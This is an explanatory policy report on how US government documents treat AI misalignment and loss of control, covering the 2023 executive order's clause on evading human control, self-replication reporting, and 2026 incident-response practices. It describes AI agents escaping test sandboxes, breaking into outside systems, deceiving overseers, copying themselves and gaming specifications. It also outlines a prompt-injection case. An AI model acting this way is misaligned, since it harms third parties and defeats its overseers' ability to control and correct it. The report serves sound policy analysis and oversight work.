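# Loss of control and misalignment in US government AI documents

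## Misuse, misalignment, loss of control, and the kinds of official document

US government documents on artificial intelligence (AI) deal mostly with people who might use it to do harm, such as criminals writing malicious software or terrorists seeking a pathogen. From 2016 onward, some passages also describe dangers from the systems themselves, which might deceive the people who oversee them, copy themselves to other machines, pursue goals that nobody gave them, or act outside their permissions.

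Passages about loss of control and misalignment appear in executive orders, presidential memoranda, strategies, technical guidance and statutes, which differ widely in legal force. A strategy may describe an alarming risk without requiring anyone to act, while a routine line in a spending law may fund years of research. The terms vary too, and officials and researchers sometimes mean different things by the same phrase.

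### Five kinds of trouble

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The system does what its user wants, as when a chatbot writes ransomware for a criminal. In an attack by an outsider, the AI system is the target. Prompt injection is one example. Someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page while doing a task for its owner follows the instruction and forwards the owner's mail to a stranger.

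In a malfunction, a system attempts its task and does it badly. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites as examples fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice.

Misalignment means that a system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers or operators did not intend. As with a malfunction, nobody wanted the result, but a misaligned system may be performing very well. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research assessment by an international group of experts, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal. *AI Forge* (2026), from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research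 at universities and companies for the Defense Department, similarly distinguishes software bugs from "failures of intent". The distinction is not always clear. The *International AI Safety Report* also counts as misaligned an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, which many engineers would have called broken.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself onto rented servers its developer cannot find and keep running after the developer switches off the original. Nobody has documented such a case outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats loss of control as hypothetical and adds the demanding condition that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Expert opinion on its likelihood ranged from implausible to likely, and some experts who gave it a modest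 probability thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers cases in which people passively cede control, so the AI need not resist them.

Misuse and misalignment are explanations of why something went wrong, and loss of control is a situation that either can lead to. For example, someone could misuse AI by building or instructing a system to escape oversight, either out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over such systems. Most misalignment doesn't come close to loss of control. In the coin example, the researchers could switch off their agent at any time.

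Official and expert lists classify these risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside faulty medical advice. In-Q-Tel (2026), the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into intentional and unintentional, which puts "unauthorized decisions" by a system in the same category as user error. Searching government texts for "loss of control" will therefore miss relevant passages worded in terms of malfunction, reliability or unintended behavior.

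### An agent that breaks out of a test

Suppose a company tests an AI agent (a model that can use tools to act on its own) on a hacking exercise inside a sealed network. The agent finds a hole in the seal, reaches the internet and, without being asked, breaks into an unrelated firm's computer, where it finds something that helps it score well. The staff notice two days later and shut it down.

The case is invented but plausible. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 unauthorized actions by agents in training or evaluation that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. He writes that about half reached an outside party.

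The break-in is a case of misalignment because the agent did what its operators had not intended. It was not misuse, since the testers wanted hacking only within the exercise and no outsider tampered with the agent. A person left the hole in the network open, but that was not an instruction to use it, so the event was not simply a malfunction of the test. How much the break-in reveals about the agent depends on its instructions. In Anthropic's incidents, according to TechRadar, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but their machines were connected to the live internet. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of a simulation has made a different error from one that knows the company is real and breaks in anyway.

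The government gave its own answer in October 2026, when three agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the executive branch's official term for AI since 29 September 2026, and for now it covers only what the law already called AI.

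The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the action. The agencies compare this with the existing legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which requires harm or imminent danger to information or an information system, or a breach of law or security policy. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

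The break-in is a cybersecurity incident for the firm that owns the computer and a control incident for the company running the test. The first term depends on what was hit, and the second on who acted. An agent that makes unauthorized payments without hacking causes only a control incident, while a person who breaks in with a stolen password causes only a cybersecurity incident. Under this scheme, a break-in by an agent still counts as a control incident if a staff misconfiguration made it possible, since the agencies list exploiting human error among their examples.

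The label has practical consequences for reporting. In the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lawyers explain that the practices call on companies to first meet their legal duties to report cyber incidents to CISA, then voluntarily send information about the agent's behavior to NIST and NSA. The mandatory report might record which vulnerability the intruder used, while the voluntary one should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and why it took them. If officials receive only the mandatory report, they may learn how to patch a server but not why an agent attacked it.

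NIST may build a similar division into its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan in which Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The invented break-in could begin as either kind of incident.

Whether the incident also counts as a loss of control depends on how strictly the term is defined. It does not meet the demanding international definition, because staff shut the agent down. But for two days nobody was directing the agent or knew that it needed stopping. The official category of "control incident" has a much lower threshold than loss of control and covers events that might be early signs of something worse. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems posed no immediate risk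 of loss of control. The disclosures that began in July do not refute that judgment, since companies did regain control of their agents, but they make it less comfortable to rely on.

The agencies' definition treats the actions of an agent under prompt injection as instructed, so it excludes them unless something else was the main cause. This is sensible for finding out whether an agent strayed by itself. The TechRadar writer calls it a blind spot, and the distinction matters little to a company that has lost its data.

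### What each kind of document can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It typically gives an official a product to deliver by a set date. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines for safe AI. The order's definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulatory agencies, which limited its reach within the government. An order can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. President Biden relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to require certain AI developers to report on their work.

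As is usual, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 places requirements on agencies but only makes requests of companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. Companies were asked to let the government examine new models for 30 days before wider release. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds in the 2027 budget for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse it was assigned. An administration can still compel companies in other ways. The same explainer mentions that this one required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

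A national security memorandum has the same legal force inside the executive branch, but it mainly addresses the defense and intelligence agencies, and the president may keep all or part of it secret. It can affect companies indirectly. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), of June 2026, directs those agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum places no duty on companies, but any company that wants to sell AI to those agencies has a reason to care about this requirement.

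An action plan is weaker in law than either. It sets out what an administration intends, and agency heads tend to take it seriously because the president can fire them. But it takes effect through other instruments, such as orders and budgets. NIST guidance is advice, though the lawyers in the National Law Review expect the October 2026 practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This forecast is plausible because courts often look to published standards when judging whether someone was careless.

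| Document | Binds companies? | Binds agencies? | Carries money? | How a new president can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Only under an existing legal power | Yes, often without independent regulators | No | Sign a new order |
| National security memorandum | No, except through contract terms | Yes, mainly defense and intelligence | No | Sign a new memorandum |
| Action plan | No | Not by itself | No | Drop or replace it |
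| NIST guidance | No, unless a law or contract adopts it | Only if a law or the White House makes it mandatory | No | Have NIST withdraw or rewrite it |
| Voluntary accord | Not in law | No | No | Stop asking companies to honor it |
| Statute | Yes, if it covers them | Yes, if it covers them | Only if it also appropriates | Cannot; only Congress can repeal it |
| Appropriation | Only those that take the money | Yes; it limits what they may spend | Yes | Ask Congress to cancel it, or let it expire |

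The Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out money without an appropriation, which is an act of Congress that provides funds, often for a single year. Congress can authorize a program by statute, and even state a sum for it, but never appropriate the money. A law that creates an AI testing center therefore doesn't necessarily fund it.

A president can quickly rescind another president's executive order, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Rescinding an order does not automatically undo what agencies have already produced under it. Published guidance stays available until somebody withdraws it, regulations stand until the agency goes through the procedure for repealing them, and signed contracts normally continue. A statute also survives a change of president, although an unsympathetic administration can enforce it weakly.

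### Four questions to put to a passage

Follow-through is what happened as a result of a passage. It is judged by whether the risk was named, a task was assigned, money was provided, and a result was produced. Suppose an executive order contained this invented sentence: "Within 180 days, the Director of NIST shall publish a test of whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer without permission."

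A document that mentions unauthorized self-copying names the risk of misalignment or loss of control, because that behavior comes from the system rather than from a malicious user. The phrase "safe and trustworthy AI" is too broad to name this risk on its own, since it covers everything from biased hiring software to leaking databases. A document can also name the risk separately from any task it assigns. For example, the 2023 executive order mentions the evasion of human control in a definition, and its instructions to agencies are in other sections.

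The task has an owner, a product and a deadline. A sentence beginning "Agencies should consider" would have none of these.

The sentence does not mention money, so whether the test has new funding depends on that year's appropriations. If Congress added nothing, NIST would have to pay for the test out of its ordinary budget and take staff off other work. "Existing funds only" is the fair description here, but it does not mean that nobody could do the test.

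The last question cannot be answered until day 180, and perhaps not for some time after. A published test that other people can run counts as a result. A workshop about the test, or a draft that never becomes final, counts for less. If a new president rescinded the order on day 100, the duty would lapse, though NIST might publish the test anyway. The four questions are worth asking separately because instructions quite often produce no results, and results sometimes appear when no instruction is in force.

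### Two meanings of "AI control"

The phrase "AI control" needs special care because it appears both in official research plans and in the technical literature. AI control is one of the research areas of AI Forge, a program DARPA runs with NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, largely through grants to universities. Other areas include interpretability and adversarial robustness. Interpretability is research into why an AI system behaves as it does, including what happens inside it. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone attacks or manipulates it.

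DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This broad definition includes training a model to have the right goals, which researchers usually call alignment, and getting it to stop and ask when it is unsure.

Safety researchers generally use "AI control" more narrowly, for measures meant to hold even if the model is misaligned. A developer might have a weaker but trusted model check everything that a stronger model writes, or deny the stronger model any permission it could abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions AI control alongside methods for managing "potentially misaligned AI systems" and describes the field as nascent. Under DARPA's definition, which requires a system to carry out human intent, a perfectly obedient model is a success even with no safeguards around it, but researchers would say that nobody has tried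 to control it. They would consider a hostile model a success if safeguards contained it, even though it fails DARPA's definition.

DARPA's agenda covers AI control in both the broad sense and the researchers' sense. One of its five challenges under that heading is to make models steerable from within, which belongs to the broad sense. Another concerns sandboxes, which are sealed environments in which an agent can work without reaching anything else. It starts from the assumption that the agent "may not be inherently trustworthy", and gives misalignment as a reason. Whether federal money supports control in the researchers' sense is therefore clear only from the individual challenges.

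A later version of the agenda, on the portal GovSignals runs for the program, describes the area as a question of maintaining "effective authority over agents" as their abilities grow. Its topics again include enforcing limits on what agents may do and checking that they can still be steered.

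## Early official mentions, 2016 to July 2023

In June 2016 a White House subcommittee on machine learning asked for a plan to guide federal spending on AI research, particularly in areas that industry was unlikely to fund. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015. A task force of officials from the research, defense and intelligence agencies finished the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) in October. The National Science and Technology Council, the main body through which the executive branch coordinates science and technology policy, issued the plan.

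### Self-modifying systems in the 2016 plan

The task force discussed long-term danger in two sentences at the end of the chapter on safety and security, under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software substantially rewrites itself without human programmers. It called for four kinds of research to keep such systems safe.

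Self-monitoring architectures would check a system "for behavioral consistency with the original goals of human designers", to reveal any drift after it rewrote its code. Confinement strategies would prevent "the release of systems while they are being evaluated". Value learning would let a system infer what its users want, so programmers would not have to write the goals down. The task force also wanted "value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification", meaning it could be proved mathematically that a system's values would survive any change it made to its own code.

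These ideas are partly in tension. Provably permanent values are a safeguard only if they are the right ones, and a system that had learned the wrong values would be very hard to correct. The passage also refers to both designers' goals and users' goals without specifying which should take priority. The item on confinement has proved the most relevant, since the agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during training or evaluation.

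All four proposals concern systems that modify themselves, but self-modification is not the usual source of misalignment. Earlier in the chapter, the task force listed a more ordinary problem that can also occur in systems that don't modify themselves. In goal misspecification, the goals programmed into a system "may not match the goals that were intended by the programmer". The task force took the list from a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems.

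The plan also mentions control briefly in other parts. The task force noted that people tend to trust complex systems that are "recoverable", meaning that the user can take back control. The ethics chapter describes a design in which a separate monitor judges the actions of the working AI. This resembles what researchers call AI control, but the monitor was meant to enforce law and ethics, and the task force did not assume that the working AI might be hostile. The footnotes cite early AI safety research, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, and a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's.

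The White House expressed less concern in a companion report of the same month, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the report's key judgment that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The council's technology committee reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the milder ones already visible, such as security and privacy, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

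This argument is sound for much of the safety chapter, because verification and protection against attack are worth having in either case. It is weaker for confinement and for values that survive self-modification, because nobody needed those for the systems of 2016 and work on privacy would not have produced them. Progress on them depended on the committee's other recommendation, research on longer-term capabilities, and so on whether anyone funded it.

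### The 2019 and 2023 updates

The first Trump administration's update, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), keeps most of the 2016 text, including the passage on self-modifying systems word for word, and adds new material at the front of each chapter. Its safety chapter calls for methods to make the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" safe, and for those methods to keep pace with the systems' capability. This extends the 2016 idea of confinement beyond systems that rewrite themselves. The chapter also calls for techniques to establish that a system "does exactly what it is supposed to do and no more".

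Most of the new material, however, is about attackers. The editors warned that people could make an AI system "learn the wrong thing", which sounds like misalignment, but their example was an enemy corrupting the training data. They listed three research programs on attacks on AI systems, two from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, and one from DARPA. The Transportation Department had issued guidance on automated vehicles, and under ethics the editors mentioned a DARPA program on explaining AI decisions. They listed nothing on value learning or self-modification.

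The safety chapter of the Biden administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (National Science and Technology Council, 2023) includes among long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI "or other means". With "or other means", the update drops the 2016 assumption that the danger depends on software rewriting itself. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on information technology, dates the update 23 May 2023.

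The same paragraph names specification gaming, in which a system "gradually learns to achieve numerical requirements but somehow avoids accomplishing the desired task". For example, a cleaning robot that scores points whenever its camera detects no dirt could learn to cover the camera. The paragraph also warns that AI might become so entangled in daily life that it causes large social or environmental harm that nobody can now predict.

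The 2023 plan describes the danger more strongly than earlier editions did but is less specific about how to address it. It says only that the risks are hard to quantify and need more research. Its safety chapter drops the four research directions from 2016 and calls for methods of "monitoring" where the 2019 edition called for methods of "containment". The plan does mention a need for "appropriate metrics for goal alignment", but as an open question in the part on securing AI against attack. The executive summary's account of the safety strategy leaves out existential risk.

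### NIST's Risk Management Framework

Between the two updates, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, and the agency published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, version 1.0, in January 2023. The framework sorts an organization's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It does not discuss AI systems that evade human oversight, copy themselves or resist shutdown.

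NIST's AI Risk Management Framework includes advice for ordinary system failures. It describes safety as depending partly on "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems" that depart from what people intended or expected. It advises organizations to have mechanisms and assigned staff to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. If catastrophic risks are present, it states that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". It also acknowledges that failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict than those of traditional software.

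NIST's advice on shutting down AI systems helps with misalignment, because an operator can stop a system that pursues the wrong goal. But NIST assumed that shutdown would work, and in a loss of control it doesn't. An organization could follow the whole framework without considering whether its model might copy itself elsewhere before staff turned it off.

### Self-replication in the July 2023 commitments

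On 21 July 2023 the White House published *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a set of voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having testers look for dangerous behavior and abilities before release. They agreed to give significant attention to five areas, including "The capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The other four were biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of giving models tools; and societal risks such as bias.

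The commitments' wording covers what a model can do but not what it tends to do. A model that could copy itself if a tester asked, but never tried otherwise, would still have the capacity. Testing for capacity first is sensible, because a model that cannot copy itself poses no danger of doing so, whatever its goals. However, the commitments set no threshold for a worrying result and did not say what a company should do if it found one. They applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. The companies promised to publish reports on new models that included their safety evaluations, but could withhold anything dangerous to disclose.

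At least one company was already testing for self-replication. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, which described the model's risks, reported that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had found an early version ineffective at replicating on its own. The seven companies later told the White House they would do such tests, and the executive order of October 2023 also mentioned self-replication.

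### Who had to act on these passages

The strategic plans made no one responsible for the risk. In 2016 the task force recommended that agencies jointly decide how to carry out the whole plan, and noted that "funding programs may need to be established". It also suggested a standing working group on AI research. By 2023 such a group existed, with leaders from NSF, NIST and the Energy Department, but it covered all federal AI research.

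| Document | Was the risk named? | Was a task assigned? | Was money provided? | Was a result produced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 plan | Yes: self-modifying systems and misspecified goals | No, only a general call for research | No | A working group on all AI research |
| 2019 update | Yes, in the same words | No | No; the safety programs it lists are mostly about attacks | None specific to the passage |
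| 2023 update | Yes: existential risk and specification gaming | No | No | None specific to the passage |
| NIST framework | Only as systems departing from their intended use | Only to write the framework | None for this risk | Voluntary advice on shutting systems down |
| July 2023 commitments | Yes: self-replication | Yes, to companies, voluntarily | No federal money | Company tests, but no government test |

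Of these documents, only the July 2023 commitments assigned anyone a specific task. The plans described the danger in more detail, but agencies had no duty to act on those passages.

### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

Federal money for related research became available in February 2023, when NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited universities and nonprofits to propose research on systems that use machine learning and "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind the program, told Federal News Network that the challenge was building software that is safe at first and stays safe as it adapts to new data.

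NSF's call concerned accidents and misalignment far more than misuse. Its list of undesirable behavior included prediction errors and crashes, but also "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment. It encouraged work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models, now usually called interpretability. It excluded research on defending systems against adversaries and projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and test that claim rigorously.

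NSF planned to spend $20 million, split evenly between the 2023 and 2024 budget years, on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* compared the total with an estimate that the world had spent $10 million to $50 million on AI safety in 2020. The comparison makes NSF's contribution look larger than it was, because NSF's definition of safety included self-driving cars and power grids, which such estimates usually leave out.

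NSF ran the program with two private funders: Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has long paid for research on AI risk, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total. The call does not state how the partners split the cost, but the $5 million probably covers both funders' shares, because Open Philanthropy generally advised Good Ventures on its giving. NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners, while the two funders could observe the review and read the proposals.

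NSF (2023) announced the first awards, totaling $10.9 million, on 31 October 2023. Most of the eleven listed projects were about robots, vehicles, power systems and the mathematics of learning by trial and error. Two dealt with generative AI. Harvard researchers sought theoretical assurances, "near and long term", that such systems would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms for checking and enforcing safety constraints. None of the project summaries mentions self-modification, confinement or self-replication.

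Neither the call nor the announcement of awards mentions the strategic plans. The call came three months before the 2023 update, so the update's sentence on existential risk cannot have prompted it, and the text of the update's safety chapter does not mention the program. However, Lynne Parker headed NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems when she co-chaired the 2016 task force. Littman led the same division when it helped run the program, and he was also one of the writers of the 2023 update. They may have carried ideas between the plans and the program, but no official text states this. Open Philanthropy was more explicit about its own reasons, and filed its grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

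## The 2023 executive order's clause on evading human control

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Many of its almost 20,000 words cover matters such as immigration, privacy, discrimination and the government's own use of AI, but two short passages concern AI that might escape human direction. One defines a "dual-use foundation model" and gives the evasion of human control as an example of risk. The other lists self-replication among the test results that companies had to report. In July, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test whether their models could copy themselves, and had agreed to share safety information voluntarily. The order turned part of that promise into a legal duty (Fortune, 2023).

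### What made a model "dual-use"

"Dual-use" normally describes technology with both civilian and military uses. The order uses the term for a new legal category with several conditions.

A model had to be "trained on broad data", such as text from across the internet, and be useful in many contexts, which would leave out a program that only reads X-rays. It would "generally" use self-supervision, meaning that it learned by predicting missing parts of its data rather than from labels that people had added. It had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Finally, it had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performed very well, at "tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The drafters gave three examples of how a task could pose such a risk:

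- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The words "such as by" introduce the list, so a model could also qualify by posing a serious risk not on it, and any one risk was enough. The definition concerned what a model could do, so a model that had never deceived anyone would still qualify if it were good enough at deception to pose a serious risk.

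The phrase about easy modification greatly widens the category. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the reason for the phrase in notes that CNAS published three days after the order was signed. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying a finished one could cost a few hundred. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with access to a model can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

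The definition's last sentence applies the same logic to safeguards. Models qualify "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" that try to "prevent users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". For example, a chatbot that could give instructions for making a pathogen but reliably declines to do so is still a dual-use foundation model under the order, because the knowledge is still there and the refusal may not last.

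In *On the Executive Order*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about extinction risk from AI, called the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" mostly excellent. He objected to its minimum size because he expected that a model with 13 billion parameters might one day be just as dangerous. He was much more critical of the order's definition of AI, which comes from a 2020 statute and covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Mowshowitz asked what would happen if a system generated its own objectives. Read literally, the definition might exclude the kind of system that the clause on evading human control seems to describe. This gap is probably smaller than it looks, since people set the objective in training even when a system ends up pursuing something else.

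### Who does the evading?

The clause does not specify who evades human control. It could be the AI system, which would make the clause about misalignment and loss of control. The system might give its developers false answers about what it had done, or write code whose purpose its reviewers could not follow. It could also be a person using the model, which would make the clause about another kind of misuse. A company might use AI to fabricate safety records for an inspector, or a hacker might use it to disguise malicious software from the staff who monitor a network. The order does not define control, oversight, deception or obfuscation.

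The best evidence that the clause is about users evading control is the sentence on safeguards, which applies to all three examples. It describes safeguards that stop *users* from exploiting unsafe capabilities, and a model deceiving its own developers is not something a user exploits. The verbs also support this reading, since a model that lowers barriers or enables attacks is helping someone else, and "permitting" seems to continue the pattern. If the drafters had meant that the model itself might escape, "evading human control" would have been simpler.

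The argument from the verb "permitting" is weaker than it seems, because its grammatical subject is the risky task, not the model. Skill at deception could permit a model to escape its overseers as easily as it could permit a person to escape the police.

The strongest evidence for the model reading is the phrase "human control", which usually refers to control over machines. Someone who hides from a regulator is evading the law or an inspection, and there would be little reason to add that the inspector is human. The order also distinguishes a system that misbehaves from a person who misuses it. Its definition of red-teaming as a search for flaws lists "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" separately from risks from "misuse of the system". Unlike the weapons example, which mentions non-experts, the control example mentions no person.

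The model reading fits the clause better. The drafters may have written the sentence on safeguards with weapons and hacking in mind, without considering how it applied to evading human control. But the wording is broad enough to cover both kinds of evasion, which would need different tests. An evaluator would test the user reading by asking the model to help someone pass a false identity check, and the model reading by giving the model a reason to hide something from its operators and seeing whether it succeeded.

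Readers at the time paid the clause little attention. Jacob Taylor, reporting for the American Institute of Physics, explained the whole category using its weapons example. Mowshowitz quoted the clause but singled out the phrases on modification and weapons for praise. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani correctly noted in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that the order does not mention artificial general intelligence or existential risk. If the clause refers to models themselves evading control, it is the closest the order comes to mentioning either.

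Scharre called all three risks (AI-assisted weapons, AI-assisted hacking and loss of control) "somewhat speculative" and added that the most advanced models already showed early signs of such abilities. He did not say that loss of control was more far-fetched than the other two.

### The legal basis for company reports

The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies under the Defense Production Act.

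The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that any major use of the Act must serve the "national defense", a term Congress has defined to include much more than weapons. It covers protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies, including reducing the effects of a hazard on civilians. The order's drafters borrowed some of this language when they tied the reports to the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The firm's lawyers did not say whether a court would accept that link, and they expected the question to draw attention in the following months. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2023) expected the reports to also help the Commerce Department refine its export controls, which has little to do with safety.

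The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, and it continued for as long as they did so. They had to report three kinds of information:

- **Training:** current and planned work on such models, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they were protected.
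- **Testing:** the results of red-team tests based on guidance from NIST, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

NIST had until July 2024 to write its guidance. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, a model's ability to affect physical or online events by using software or tools, and its potential for "self-replication or propagation".

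The four areas closely follow those in the July 2023 commitments, but omit the fifth, bias and other societal risks. The order adds the word "propagation" without defining it. The term presumably covers a model that spreads across a network like a computer worm, whether or not it starts a complete working copy of itself each time. Like the commitments, the order concerns what a model is able to do, so the item would cover both a model that copied itself against its operators' wishes and one that did so only because a criminal told it to.

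The four areas omit evading human control, which is in the definition, and include self-replication, which is not. A company that found its model deceiving testers had no clear duty to include the result in this interim report unless the deception came up in one of the four areas. The order also required companies to report tests but not to run them, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to send.

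### A computing threshold in place of a test

The drafters told the secretary of commerce to define technical conditions for reporting, rather than expecting anyone to check whether each new model could deceive people. They also set an interim rule based on computing power. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

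Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Officials intended the threshold to cover the next generation of models but no existing ones. Scharre cited leaked information that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. The computing power used to train large models was doubling about every ten months, so it would take about two years to grow fivefold. Morrison Foerster calculated that the threshold was about 318 times the computing power used to train the 2020 model GPT-3.

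The interim rule does not mention the definition of a dual-use foundation model, although the required reports concern only such models. Morrison Foerster suggested that the drafters assumed any model above the threshold would meet the definition. That assumption fits very large chatbots better than biological models. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, thought the biological threshold was meant to catch narrow, specialized models, which would probably not meet the definition's requirements of broad data and wide use.

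The interim duty depended only on whether a model was above the threshold, regardless of how well it could deceive, so the dispute over the control clause made no practical difference to that duty.

### A worked example

Suppose that in early 2024 a company trains a general-purpose model on 60,000 of the best chips then available, all in one data center. Fist estimated that about 50,000 such chips reach the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, so this cluster's theoretical maximum is about 1.2 × 10²⁰. He also assumed that a training run achieves about 30 percent of the maximum, or 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for this cluster.

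The run lasts 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. In that time the cluster performs roughly 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, almost twice the model threshold of 10²⁶, which it passes on day 33.

The company cannot safely wait until then to report. The interim rule refers to a model that "was trained" with that much computing power, which suggests a finished run, but the duty also covers planned work and companies that merely intend to build such a model. Once the Commerce Department had imposed the requirement, the company would have had to send:

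- its plans for the run and updates as it continued, with a description of the physical and digital security around it
- a statement of who owned and held the weights, with the measures protecting them
- the location of the cluster and its total computing power, if the company owned the cluster and did not rent it
- the results of whatever red-team tests it had run in the four areas, and any steps it had taken to meet safety objectives

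If a company's testers told its finished model to install a working copy of itself on a rented server, and the model copied its files but failed to start the copy, the company would have to report that result. It would also have to report any related precaution, such as blocking the model's access to outside networks. If the company had also noticed the model lying to testers about an unrelated task, the order's interim list would not clearly require it to report this.

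The company could release the model the day after sending all this. Scharre pointed out that the order did not require approval before release and did not address what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate.

With half as many chips, the company would have needed about 64 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. It would have had to report on the model but not on the cluster, which would have been below the reporting threshold. A second company that downloaded the model and modified it would probably have had nothing to report. Narayanan and his co-authors considered this an obvious limitation, since modifying a model is cheap and can greatly change its behavior.

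### How much of the order concerned misuse

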